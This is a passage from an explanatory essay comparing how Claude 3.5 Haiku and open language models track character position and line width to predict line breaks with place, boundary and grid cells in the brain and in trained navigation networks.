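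They then trained a linear probe for the character count on every layer of seven models. For each model, the table gives the layer where the probe did best, its R² there, and the share of variance that three dimensions explain.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
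| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |

In the open models, the best layer was never one of the first two, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku's count is already very accurate within those layers. Three dimensions were enough for most of the open models, compared with six for Haiku. The two differences may be related. Gurnee and colleagues found that more precise counts come with more sharply curved representations, so a model that counts less precisely may need fewer dimensions.

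Sinii and Balagansky also found features with hill-shaped tuning curves in public sparse autoencoders, including one in Llama-3.1-8B that peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B that peaks near 69. In each of the three models they checked, the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features covered almost the whole line. The features' automatically generated labels often did not reflect their connection with position. They also found that the character-count curve turns clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others, but this finding deserves less weight because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing one component reverses the turn.

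These results show only that the activations vary with position. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added causal tests in Llama-3.1-8B. Their best probe was also at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86. Three dimensions held 96.8% of the variance in a helix-like curve. Deleting these dimensions sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while deleting three random dimensions had little or no effect.

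Todd and colleagues also tried to improve the model by training a small addition to its weights that pulled the layer-5 activations towards an ideal helix. This training used no information about where the line breaks belonged, but it reduced the model's average error in width from 13.5 characters to 7.3, over widths of up to 300. Ordinary training on the line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

But copying only the cleaned-up helix from the retrained model into the original one barely changed the error, which fell from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying a different low-dimensional part of the activations, or copying from later layers, recovered much more of the improvement. So the helix is necessary for good line breaks in Llama, but noise in it doesn't seem to cause most of the errors. This is consistent with the substitution experiment in Haiku. That experiment showed that a wrong count leads to a wrong prediction,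 which doesn't imply that a better count will fix a weaker model's predictions.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found related curves in the larger Llama-3.1-70B on a task without line breaks. Each prompt contained random strings of the same length, between 5 and 49 characters, and the model had to predict where the next string would end. In the attention heads that track how much of the string remains, the current position and the target length lie on two aligned curves, as the character count and line width do in Haiku. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that different models share this arrangement.

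None of the three groups traced how the heads in these models build up the count, so the evidence for that part of the account comes only from Haiku.

### Comparison with place cells in the hippocampus

Character-count features resemble place cells most clearly in their responses. Each feature is active over a limited stretch of the line, as a place cell is over a limited stretch of a track, and the active features together indicate the position. The causal evidence is also fairly strong. Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's prediction by setting the count directly, whereas O'Keefe and Speakman showed only that rats' choices in a maze agreed with their place fields.

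It is less certain which variable the features follow. A cell that fires halfway along a track might respond to the distance run or to a location in the room. *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template* describes a way to separate the two, using a track with arms that fold from a straight line into a zigzag, so that the same point on the track ends up elsewhere in the room. In text, character and token counts usually rise together. The heads' correction for token length suggests that the features follow characters, but none of these studies reports a direct test, which would compare the features' tuning curves on lines with equal numbers of characters and very different numbers of tokens.

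Animals can keep track of their position without landmarks by adding up their own movements, a process called path integration. According to *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location*, a gerbil can search for a missing pup in the dark and carry it straight back to the nest. If experimenters first rotate the gerbil too slowly for its sense of balance to register, it sets off in a direction that is wrong by the angle of the rotation. Place cells appear to receive information about self-motion. *The Dome*, which describes a virtual-reality apparatus for rats, notes that activity in the hippocampus stays tuned to location in the dark. Since movement signals carry no information about position, the brain has to sum them over time.

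Counting characters from a line break looks similar, with tokens in place of steps. A rat's earlier steps are over, so its brain must keep updating a running estimate, but a transformer still has access to all the earlier tokens. The first-layer heads make a fresh estimate at every position from the line break and the tokens, without using the previous position's estimate. The second-layer heads can use earlier estimates, but this refines the count once and does not create a total that the model carries from token to token.

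The difference affects how errors accumulate. Errors in path integration build up with each update until the animal finds a landmark, and hamsters in the dark can make only about three circuits of an arena before they lose the direction of the nest. The model's count can also become less certain along a line, because it depends on more and more estimated token lengths, but the count restarts at each line break. Some researchers explain path integration in place cells with attractor networks. The counting heads have no equivalent of an attractor network's self-sustaining bump of activity, so they would have no stored count if they could not attend to earlier tokens.

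Path integration also has an adjustable scale, or gain, which is the ratio of movement in the internal representation to movement in the world. *Continuous Bump Attractor Networks Require Explicit Error Coding for Gain Recalibration* describes an experiment in which virtual landmarks moved as the rat ran. After the landmarks disappeared, the place cells represented a stretched or compressed space, depending on which way the landmarks had moved. The nearest equivalent in the model is the average token length built into its heads, about four characters. It is an open question whether this average shifts over a long passage of unusually long tokens. The heads do correct for long tokens, but the correction is based on the tokens themselves, not on past errors.

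When a rat enters a new environment, or a familiar one with different walls or a different smell, some or all of its place cells gain, lose or move their fields, which neuroscientists call remapping. Something faintly similar happens in Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues found three features for roughly the same range, 20 to 45 characters. One is active whatever the line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line. Line width affects which features are active, but not the range they represent.

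A proper test for remapping would measure the same features in prose, code, poetry and other languages, but the published tuning curves for Haiku come from prose. Dunefsky and colleagues provide some indirect evidence against wholesale remapping between kinds of text. In Llama-3.1-70B, they found that the vectors storing target lengths for random strings, DNA sequences and sentences of a requested length match up in a consistent order. The evidence is indirect because these vectors store the target length rather than the current position.

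The character-count features do resemble place cells in an environment made of identical compartments. *Place Field Repetition and Purely Local Remapping in a Multicompartment Environment* examined whether place cells can use path integration to tell such compartments apart and, as its title indicates, found fields that repeated. The features repeat on every line, so they represent how far along a line the model is but not which line it is on.

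**Two-dimensional fields.** In an open box, a place cell fires within a patch of the floor, so its field is limited in two dimensions, while a character count has only one. Tables are a better comparison because they have both rows and columns. Gurnee and colleagues found features for the row and features for the column in plain-text tables, though they measured the row features only at the start of each row. They report no feature that is active only around one position in the table, such as the third row and fourth column, which would be the counterpart to a place field.

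A place cell is a physical neuron, whereas a character-count feature is a direction that a crosscoder found in Haiku's activations. Haiku may have no single neuron that behaves like the feature.

Place cells fire in bursts, and as a rat crosses a cell's field, the bursts come progressively earlier in each cycle of a background rhythm in the hippocampus. This shift is thought to make the code for position more precise. A character-count feature has only one strength at each token, so it has no timing within its field that could carry extra information.

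## Line-end features described as boundary cells

To predict line breaks, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compare the number of characters in the current line with the line width. A line of 42 characters is nearly full if the limit is 50, but about half full if the limit is 80. Gurnee and colleagues found features that respond to the number of characters remaining in the line, and they liken these to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a particular distance from a wall.

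### Matching the count to the width

Haiku stores the width of each line on the newline token that ends it. Different features are active there for different, overlapping ranges of width. The model seems to compute width much as it computes the character count, although it partly uses other attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues do not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, but it might use the longest one or an average that favours recent lines.

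An attention head can compare the two numbers through the calculation that decides where it attends. It multiplies the vector x at the current position by a matrix W_Q, and the vector y at an earlier position by another matrix, W_K. The score for that earlier position is the dot product of the results,

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y),

which is large when the two results point in similar directions. A step called the softmax then turns the scores for all earlier positions into attention weights that add up to 1.

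This comparison would fail if the model stored each number as a length along a straight line, because the head could do little more than multiply the count by the width. A count of 45 would score 45 × 50 = 2,250 against a width of 50, but 4,500 against a width of 100, so the line with more room left would score higher. If the numbers lie on a curve instead, a matrix can rotate the count until it lines up with a slightly larger width.

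Some of Haiku's heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, do this. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width alongside their 150 for the count, and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the residual stream, each count was most similar to the equal width, but the similarity never exceeded about 0.25. After multiplication by one boundary head's matrices, the highest similarity was close to 1, and each count matched a width slightly larger than itself. The matrices of a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

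A boundary head therefore attends to the newline when the count is a little below the width, whether 45 characters out of 50 or 95 out of 100. It also works with other separators, such as double newlines and vertical bars, because the part of the head that matches the numbers is independent of the part that copies the separator type.

### A worked example with circles

A simplified version of the curve shows why the model needs more than two dimensions for this. Suppose that each character turns a point by 2 degrees around a circle, so that a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. A head tuned to 5 remaining characters turns the count forward by 10 degrees. If all the vectors have length 1, the score with r characters remaining is

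cos(2(r − 5)),

with the angle in degrees. The score is 1.00 at 5 remaining characters, but still 0.94 at 15, so the head barely distinguishes a line that is almost full from one with room for two or three more words.

A second circle that turns 12 degrees per character is much more sensitive, and its score at 15 is −0.50. But the circle completes a full turn every 30 characters, so it can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 35. The average of the two scores works better than either alone.

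| Characters remaining | 2 degrees per character | 12 degrees per character | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.94 | −0.50 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.87 | −1.00 | −0.07 |
| 35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

At 15 remaining characters, the average drops to 0.22. The false match at 35 is weaker than on the fast circle alone, and a third circle that turned 7 degrees per character would reduce it to 0.21. Each circle takes up two dimensions, so a sharper match requires more dimensions.

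The average falls below zero and then rises again, a pattern known as ringing. Ringing also occurs in Haiku's boundary heads. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it does little harm because the softmax weights the highest scores so heavily that weaker matches receive little attention.

Haiku's curve is approximately a set of circles. No single matrix can slide an arbitrary winding curve along itself, but a matrix can slide a curve built from circles that turn at different rates by rotating each circle by its own angle. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such circles to the count curve and captured at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions. The circles don't account for dilation, which may explain part of the gap.

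### Several heads with different offsets

Even when the match is sharp, one boundary head's output is ambiguous about how many characters remain in the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that one such head produced similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. A single bump-shaped tuning curve is ambiguous in the same way, because it takes the same values on both sides of its peak.

Haiku resolves the ambiguity with several heads that rotate the count by different amounts. In one layer, the output of one head changes most between 0 and 10 remaining characters and again between 15 and 20, that of a second between 10 and 20, and that of a third between 5 and 15. So anywhere from 0 to 20 remaining characters, at least one of the three is sensitive to small changes in the number. Other layers contain similar sets, usually of about three heads.

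Each head's output varies along a nearly straight line. The sum of these outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of remaining characters evenly spaced along it. These two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the model's representation of the characters remaining, measured for values below 40. The character count needs six dimensions to capture a similar share, probably because it covers a much larger range.

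The heads fit the description of a population code because their tuning curves overlap and their sum represents a value that no single head represents clearly. The model also uses this value. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the two dimensions, prediction errors rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. In the aluminum prompt, the word and its punctuation need ten characters, but only eight remain. When they replaced the activations for eight remaining characters with the averages for other numbers, the strength of the model's line-break prediction changed.

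### From characters remaining to a line break

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads activate a family of features that the researchers compare to boundary cells. These features respond to the space left on the line regardless of which word comes next, so the model still has to check whether that word fits.

Later features combine the length of the likely next word with the space remaining on the line. Some, called break predictors, are active only when the word is too long to fit. Others, called break suppressors, are active when the word only just fits, and they make a newline less likely. On the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature was a break predictor, and its two largest inputs were a boundary feature and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum".

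To see how the model makes this comparison, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations near the final layers for each number of remaining characters and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two quantities varied in nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph. With remaining characters on the horizontal axis and word length on the vertical, the aluminum prompt is at (8, 10), above the diagonal where the two are equal, so the line should break. A companion prompt describes the element with atomic number 50. Its answer, "tin", needs only five characters with its space and full stop, which puts the prompt at (8, 5), below the diagonal, so the word fits.

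Gurnee and colleagues fitted a flat boundary of this kind to the averages and tested it on real data, where it achieved an AUC of 0.91. Given one random position where the line should break and another where it should not, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. The remaining errors come partly from the simplicity of the three-dimensional picture and partly from the model's incorrect predictions of the next word. The researchers acknowledge that the model must use a more complicated method for words of several tokens, which they could not identify.

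Haiku also has features for lines that ended early. If a line stops 12 characters short of the usual width, the next word probably has at least 12 characters, since a shorter one would have fitted. These features help the model predict the word after the break. A researcher who looks only quickly at examples might dismiss them as ordinary newline features.

### What boundary cells respond to

The term "boundary cell" can refer to both border cells, which fire close to an edge, and the boundary vector cells of Burgess's model. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* describes boundary vector cells as tuned to specific distances and directions. Gurnee and colleagues cite the 2008 paper that introduced border cells, but the features they describe respond at various distances from the line end, so they are more like boundary vector cells. The mismatched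 citation matters little, because Burgess reports that recent measurements show that border cells are a subset of boundary vector cells.

In *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum*, Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues (2014) used the barrier test that Burgess had suggested for border cells. A cell that fires just north of a box's south wall should also fire just north of a new barrier running west to east. They tested 57 cells that fired near the edge of a walled enclosure, and 42 gained a second field in the predicted place.

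They also tested drops by pushing three square platforms together to form one long surface, then moving them 10 cm apart to create new edges with no walls. All nine boundary vector cells that suited this test gained fields at the gaps on the rats' first exposure. The cells therefore seem to respond to the edge of the available space, even though a wall and a drop look and feel very different. Boundary heads that treat vertical bars like newlines also respond to different kinds of boundary.

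*(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum* (Lever, 2026) reports that boundary vector cells kept their preferred distances and directions across enclosures, even though place cells recorded at the same time remapped completely. Haiku's boundary features also keep their meaning when the line width changes, because they represent distance from the end of the line.

The cells and the features rely on different information. A rat can see or touch a wall, but the end of a line in a prompt does not exist until someone breaks the line, so Haiku has to infer it from earlier lines. Some boundary vector cells are more like the features in this respect. Lever describes vector trace cells, which have an additional capacity for memory and continue to respond to a barrier after an experimenter has removed it.

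### Place from boundaries, or boundaries from place

In 2000, Tom Hartley, Neil Burgess and colleagues set out in full the model that had predicted boundary vector cells as inputs to place cells. Burgess and Hartley, in *Orientational and geometric determinants of place and head-direction*, restate it. A boundary vector cell with preferred distance d and preferred direction φ responds to a piece of wall at distance r and direction θ in proportion to

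exp(−(r − d)² / 2σ_r²) × exp(−(θ − φ)² / 2σ_a²).

The cell's firing rate is the sum of these responses over all the walls around the animal. The angular width σ_a is fixed at 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, but the distance width grows with the preferred distance:

σ_r = 12.2 cm × (1 + d / 183 cm).

A cell tuned to a wall 183 cm away is twice as broadly tuned as one tuned to a wall right beside the animal. Haiku's character-count features show a similar dilation, and they also measure distance from an edge, the start of the line.

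In the model, a place cell adds up the rates f₁ to fₙ of a few boundary vector cells, subtracts a threshold T and fires if anything is left:

F = A[f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ − T]₊.

Suppose a place cell has two inputs, one tuned to 30 cm from the west wall and the other to 30 cm from the east wall, ignoring the angular part for simplicity. In a 60 cm wide box, both inputs peak in the middle, so the cell has a single field there. In a 90 cm box, the peaks are 30 and 60 cm from the west wall, and since each input is about 14 cm wide, they merge into one broad field. In a 120 cm box, the peaks are 60 cm apart and the field splits in two, as long as a single input can exceed the threshold. O'Keefe and Burgess's recordings in four boxes showed this kind of stretching.

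The model of place cells derives a position from distances to walls. Haiku appears to work in the opposite order, deriving the distance to the end of the line from a position and a line width. The contrast is only partial, because Haiku's position is itself a distance from the previous line break. If every line in a passage had the same width, a researcher could not tell from tuning curves alone whether a feature responded to the distance from the start of the line or the distance to its end. Varying the width distinguishes the two possibilities, much as varying the size of the box did for place cells.

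Researchers also dispute whether boundary cells come before place cells in the brain's signal pathway. The subiculum, where Lever found boundary vector cells, is usually regarded as an output region of the hippocampus. If signals mainly flow from place cells to the subiculum, it is hard to see how boundary cells there could create place fields. Stewart and colleagues reply that signals from the subiculum can return to the hippocampus indirectly, and that border cells also exist in the entorhinal cortex, which projects directly to place cells.

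Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026), in *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, argue that the subiculum's boundary responses come from place cells. In their model, each subicular cell adds up the place-cell activity expected in the near future, giving less weight to later moments. Rats tend to run along walls, so a rat beside a wall will probably be further along it soon afterwards. A compact place field near a wall therefore becomes a long strip beside it, like the field of a boundary cell.

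Bennett and colleagues trained this model on the paths of real rats. The same test classified 35.6% of its units and 41.1% of 1,285 recorded subicular cells as boundary vector cells. The recorded fields clustered close to the walls and lined up with them, as the model predicts, whereas standard versions of the older theory spread preferred directions evenly. The new model can reproduce the doubling of fields at a barrier, but only if some of its input place fields double first. The researchers suggest that border cells in the entorhinal cortex may help form place fields, and that place cells may then produce boundary responses in the subiculum.

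Haiku's order therefore doesn't by itself count against the comparison. The difference in mechanism is a stronger reason for caution, because Bennett and colleagues derive boundary responses from the animal's habits of movement, while a boundary head compares two stored numbers.

The model of memory that Burgess built with Sue Becker may be a closer match. In it, connections run both ways between place cells and cells tuned to the distances of surrounding objects. When the model is cued to simulate a person imagining that they are near the cathedral in a familiar square, its place cells settle on that location and reactivate the cells for the distances and directions of the other buildings. Like Haiku, the model combines a position with a remembered layout to locate the edges, but it does this through learned associations in a recurrent network and has no counterpart to the rotation.

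### What guided the discovery

Gurnee and colleagues describe how they found the boundary heads, and mention boundary cells only afterward. They first tried training probes and altering activations without looking at features, but made little progress. For example, they had not yet separated the line width from the character count, and did not expect the model to store the width only on newlines.

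The researchers made their breakthrough using an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence a prediction and by how much. It showed that features on the previous newline promoted the prediction of another newline. In the attention scores behind this influence, the most important pair of features represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and a current character count of 35 to 50. Several count features were often active at once, which suggested that each covered part of a continuous curve. The researchers then investigated the attention heads involved.

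After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others. An attention head can only mix and linearly transform the vectors it reads, so it can't add curvature that its inputs lack. Each head's output is nearly straight, so several heads had to contribute to the curved representation of the characters remaining. This argument relies on geometry and how attention works, not on neurons.

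The comparison with boundary cells could have suggested the same thing, since these cells come in families with different preferred distances. But it would not have explained why Haiku needs a family, and the published account gives no sign that the researchers used the comparison this way. They did use a method that neuroscientists also use. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their roles became clear only when the researchers measured their responses to artificial text with known widths.

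In neuroscience, the idea of a boundary cell contributed more to the discovery. Lever recalls wondering whether the cells that Burgess's model required might exist. He also had other reasons to study the subiculum, including earlier reports that boundaries influenced its neurons, and he turned to it only after two attempts to record from the entorhinal cortex had failed. But he could use the model to predict where a second field should appear when he inserted a barrier, which gave him a way to test what he had found.

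A similar test could still make the term useful for language models. Suppose some earlier lines in a passage are 50 characters wide and others 80. A boundary head scores each newline separately, so on a long line it might attend to the 50-character newlines at around 45 characters and to the 80-character ones at around 75. The features it drives would have two active ranges on one line, like a boundary cell's doubled field. If Haiku first merges the widths into a single estimate, the features should have only one range. Gurnee and colleagues say they did not study documents with varying line widths.

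## Place, grid and border units in networks that navigate

Gurnee and colleagues worked out what Haiku's features do before comparing them to boundary cells. Researchers studying networks that navigate often started from the brain's known cell types instead. They looked for units with the same tuning and treated a match as evidence of what the brain's cells are for. For example, if a network trained only to track its position develops grid units, the brain may have grid cells because it also tracks position.

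Grid cells are well suited to path integration because they come in modules, groups of cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that the active cell in a module and the animal's next step together determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is.

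Suppose that, on a straight track, one grid-cell module has three cells that are active one at a time in a pattern that repeats every three steps, and another has four cells whose pattern repeats every four steps. The pair of active cells then repeats only every 12 steps, so seven cells can distinguish 12 positions. With place cells that have one field each, this would take 12 cells.

### Grid-like units in trained networks

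In 2018, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to output their x and y coordinates after a series of movements. They added noise and penalised high activity to roughly imitate biological limits. Some units developed grid-like maps, although the lattices were often square rather than triangular, and others were active in parallel bands.

Andrea Banino and colleagues published a larger model in the same year. They trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each with a single bump-shaped field. They found grid-like units in a layer that received the recurrent network's output. During training, they applied dropout to this layer, randomly switching off half of its units at a time.

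Researchers find grid units by averaging each unit's activity at every position in a simulated arena and then calculating a grid score from the resulting map. The score is high if the map matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees but not by 30. It measures how the unit responds to position.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, tried to explain why the patterns appear. They also criticised Banino's result because smoothed random noise produced equally good hexagonal patterns. In their own networks, units could not have negative activity, and the simulated place cells had a ring of inhibition around each field. These networks developed clear triangular lattices.

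### What the training target contributes

The dispute came to focus on the ring of inhibition. In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete reported in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that they had trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the type of network, the training method and the form in which the network had to give its position. A network passed the navigation test if its average error was below 10 cm, and it counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a high grid score.

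Most networks learned to track their position, but few passed the lenient test for grid cells. Networks trained to output coordinates or simple bump-shaped place fields did not develop grids. Grids appeared only when the place fields included the inhibitory ring, and only for some versions of the ring.

A little mathematics shows why the ring matters. Sorscher and colleagues made it by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one. Any such shape is a sum of waves of different lengths. If the two bumps have equal volume, the strength of the waves with frequency k is proportional to

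exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − exp(−σ_I²k²/2),

where σ_E is the width of the narrow bump and σ_I that of the wide one. At k = 0, which stands for a uniform level of activity, the two terms cancel. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the expression is largest at k ≈ 0.08 per centimetre, which corresponds to waves about 78 cm long. Without the second term it would be largest at k = 0, and no wavelength would stand out.

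The target therefore favours a particular wavelength before the network is trained. Three sets of waves of this length, at 60 degrees to one another, add up to a triangular lattice. Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains why units whose activity cannot go negative should settle on this combination. But the theory also implies that the researcher's choice of widths sets the grid spacing, since doubling both widths doubles the wavelength. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the spacing in trained networks followed the width of the target.

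They also found that the papers described two bumps of equal height, but the code scaled each bump to sum to 1 across the output units, giving the bumps roughly equal volume. With equal heights, a bump twice as wide has four times the volume, so the uniform level dominates again, and networks trained with equal heights did not develop grids. Of 1,086 runs with other relative heights, one had better grid scores than networks trained with the scaled version. Two runs that differed from that run only in their random starting point scored poorly.

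Real place cells have fields of various sizes, and many have several fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells these properties, the networks tracked position just as well but no longer developed grids. The networks that did develop grids did not form several modules. In the brain, grid spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

Sorscher and colleagues replied later that year. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) give the critics' account of the reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. In that account, Sorscher and colleagues treated the objection as a complaint about undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the 2019 theory already explained when grids should appear. They maintained that grids were robust to the width of the target and that simple bumps could also produce lattices with suitable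 settings, and they provided new code to demonstrate this.

The critics tested both points. The reply had varied the target's width only between 11 and 13 cm. When the critics varied it between 8 and 20 cm, grids often disappeared, even in networks as large as those in the reply. The new code did produce square lattices from simple bumps, but with a more elaborate network that used heavy dropout. Less dropout, a different learning rate or a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) made the lattices disappear without harming path integration.

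*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had already reported a similar sensitivity in a network that navigated by vision alone and had no memory. Square grids became common when the researchers raised the learning rate and stopped limiting the size of each update. A network without memory cannot add up its movements, so grid-like units are not a reliable sign of path integration.

The disagreement is partly about emphasis. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the theory, states in its highlights that networks trained to path integrate with non-negative firing develop hexagonal grid cells. That statement omits the inhibitory ring, without which the result largely disappears.

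Dorrell and Whittington take a middle position. They don't consider sensitivity to settings a fatal problem, since the brain could simply use the right settings. They see a more serious problem in the inhibitory ring, because simple bumps fit recorded place cells better. But they also point out that path integration gives the lattices a shared orientation, as in a real module. Without it, models trained on the same kind of target still form lattices, but these fall into two groups turned 30 degrees from each other.

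More recent models drop the assumption that path integration is enough. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two, their own and one from Schaeffer and colleagues, that develop several aligned modules without having them built in. Both combine path integration with limits on activity and a rule that rewards the network for separating positions it might confuse, but only until they are distinct. The critics do think that training can produce grid cells, but they want researchers to state all the conditions required.

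### Path integration without the grid units

Realistic grid units may have little to do with how a network tracks its position. Dorrell and Whittington describe work by Vemund Schøyen, Markus Pettersen and their colleagues, who found that standard recurrent networks could path integrate without their grid units. Units active in parallel bands seemed to path integrate instead. A later analysis found that these networks split movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems and solve each with a ring attractor. The networks then build their grid units from the bands because the training target rewards grids.

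Evidence from animals suggests the opposite. In one experiment, removing a type of receptor from the region around the hippocampus disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration. Researchers have also estimated the connections between grid cells and neighbouring cells that respond to both grid position and direction of movement. These connections were shifted in the direction of movement, as is needed to move a bump of activity along. No trained network has yet reproduced this arrangement.

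*Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, by Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, describes another model, a network that path integrates but has no grid units. The network receives only its velocity and a signal that identifies which of six environments it is in. Its output units develop place fields, while most of the spatially tuned units that feed them respond near walls. When the researchers lengthened a familiar square box, the place fields stretched and some split in two, as O'Keefe and Burgess had found in rats.

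The place fields are less surprising than the responses to walls, because Pettersen and colleagues read out position with a method inspired by place cells. The method assigns each output unit a centre and estimates position as the average of the centres, weighted by activity, which works best if each unit is active in one compact area. They did not require the earlier units to respond to walls. The result shows that border-like units can support place-like ones, but not that the brain works this way.

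Labels can also be ambiguous even when the tuning is clear. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* reports that 22.9% of the units in a navigating agent responded to the same region across different environments, often near the edge. These units resemble both boundary cells and hippocampal neurons that respond to a location and remap little. Another 65.8% responded to combinations of location and landmarks.

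### Spatial units in untrained vision networks

These networks had all learned to navigate. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for spatial cell types in networks that had not. They placed a simulated agent at 289 positions on the square floor of a virtual laboratory and recorded 24 views in different directions from each. They fed the views to image classifiers, including VGG-16, a convolutional network like InceptionV1. Some of the classifiers had learned to recognise objects, and others still had random weights.

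Many units in VGG-16 met published criteria for place, border or head direction cells, and most met more than one. Such units also appeared in the untrained networks. A linear regression could predict the agent's position, direction and distance from the nearest wall from the activity of either the trained or the untrained networks, with errors far below chance.

Nearby positions have similar views, so almost any smooth function of the view will vary smoothly with position. A unit that responds to a dark vertical edge may be most active where a window frame fills the view, and a map of its average activity at each floor position can look like a place field. The brightness-tuned transistors in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor were probably a similar case.

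Luo and colleagues then removed the units with the strongest spatial tuning and fitted a new regression to the rest. Accuracy barely changed, even when they removed a large share of the place-like units. Removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units that the original regression relied on most reduced accuracy more, which suggests that the units that best fitted the labels were not the ones that carried the most usable information.

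These results give two reasons to doubt that a unit's label reveals its function. A unit can meet the criteria for a place cell in a network that has never had to locate anything, so meeting them is poor evidence that the unit's function is to locate things. Even where position matters, the information about it may be spread across units that don't fit any named cell type. A researcher who finds place-like units in a network therefore needs to compare them with those in an untrained copy.

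Luo and colleagues fitted a new regression each time they removed units, so their test shows only that the remaining units contained enough information. It doesn't show that a system already relying on the removed units would work without them. One reviewer, whose comments eLife published with the paper, said that to show spatial cells are superfluous, the researchers would need to remove them from a network that actually navigates and see whether it still could.

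One reviewer also defended cell types by arguing that names such as "place cell" describe an observation and need not imply anything about what the cell is for. Moser chose the name "border cell" on the same principle. But if a name implies so little, using it for a network's units cannot support the conclusion that the network navigates as a brain does.

A second defence is that the units are less like the brain's cells than their names imply. Most of the spatially tuned units in the vision network also depended on the direction of view, and only a small minority were place-like units that did not. The border-like units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle, whereas many border cells in the brain fire whichever way the animal faces. The published criteria for identifying these cell types may be too loose.

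The best evidence for the defenders comes from experiments that do more than measure tuning. Head direction cells still work in the dark, where an image classifier has nothing to respond to. When a prominent landmark moves, head direction cells also shift together, including those for directions facing away from it. Separate responses to the view would not explain this. Luo and colleagues did not test for grid cells, whose regular lattices would be harder to get from views of a room.

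Units that are present in a network before training may still be useful. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, point out that grid cell activity in animals can precede any experience of navigation. They interpret this to mean that the circuit is largely ready in advance and that the animal then aligns it with the world by moving around.

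In their response, Luo and colleagues said they were offering a baseline for other claims, not a model of the brain. They planned to blur the images to match a rat's eyesight, vary the room and test for remapping. The work is convincing as a baseline, but its title goes further than the evidence, because no one has ruled out that the brain's spatial cells do better than this baseline.

### A transformer with learned position codes

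Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*, base their comparison on equations instead of similar-looking units. Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so transformers need a position code, a vector that marks where each item belongs. Many use a fixed pattern of sines and cosines. Whittington and colleagues let the network learn the code from movement:

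e_{t+1} = σ(e_t W_a).

Here e_t is the position code at step t, W_a is a learned matrix for the action a (such as moving north), and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Attention compares only the position codes and retrieves only the network's observations from the matching positions.

Suppose the network starts at a cat, moves north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, and then moves west. It has never taken that last step, but the four moves form a square, so it should predict the cat. To do so, it must learn matrices that return the position code to its starting value after the four moves. Attention then matches the new code to the first one and retrieves the cat. The network trained in many environments with different contents, so it could not succeed by memorising one layout.

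Some components of the learned code had grid-like maps and others had bands. Whittington and colleagues say explicitly that this resemblance is not their reason for relating transformers to the brain. Their reason is a mathematical link with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an existing model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring cortex. The model stores each memory as a vector p that combines a place with what was there. Given a cue q, one step of recall produces

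(q · p₁)p₁ + (q · p₂)p₂ + … + (q · pₙ)pₙ,

which is a sum of the memories weighted by their similarity to the cue. Attention does the same, except that it passes the similarities through a softmax first.

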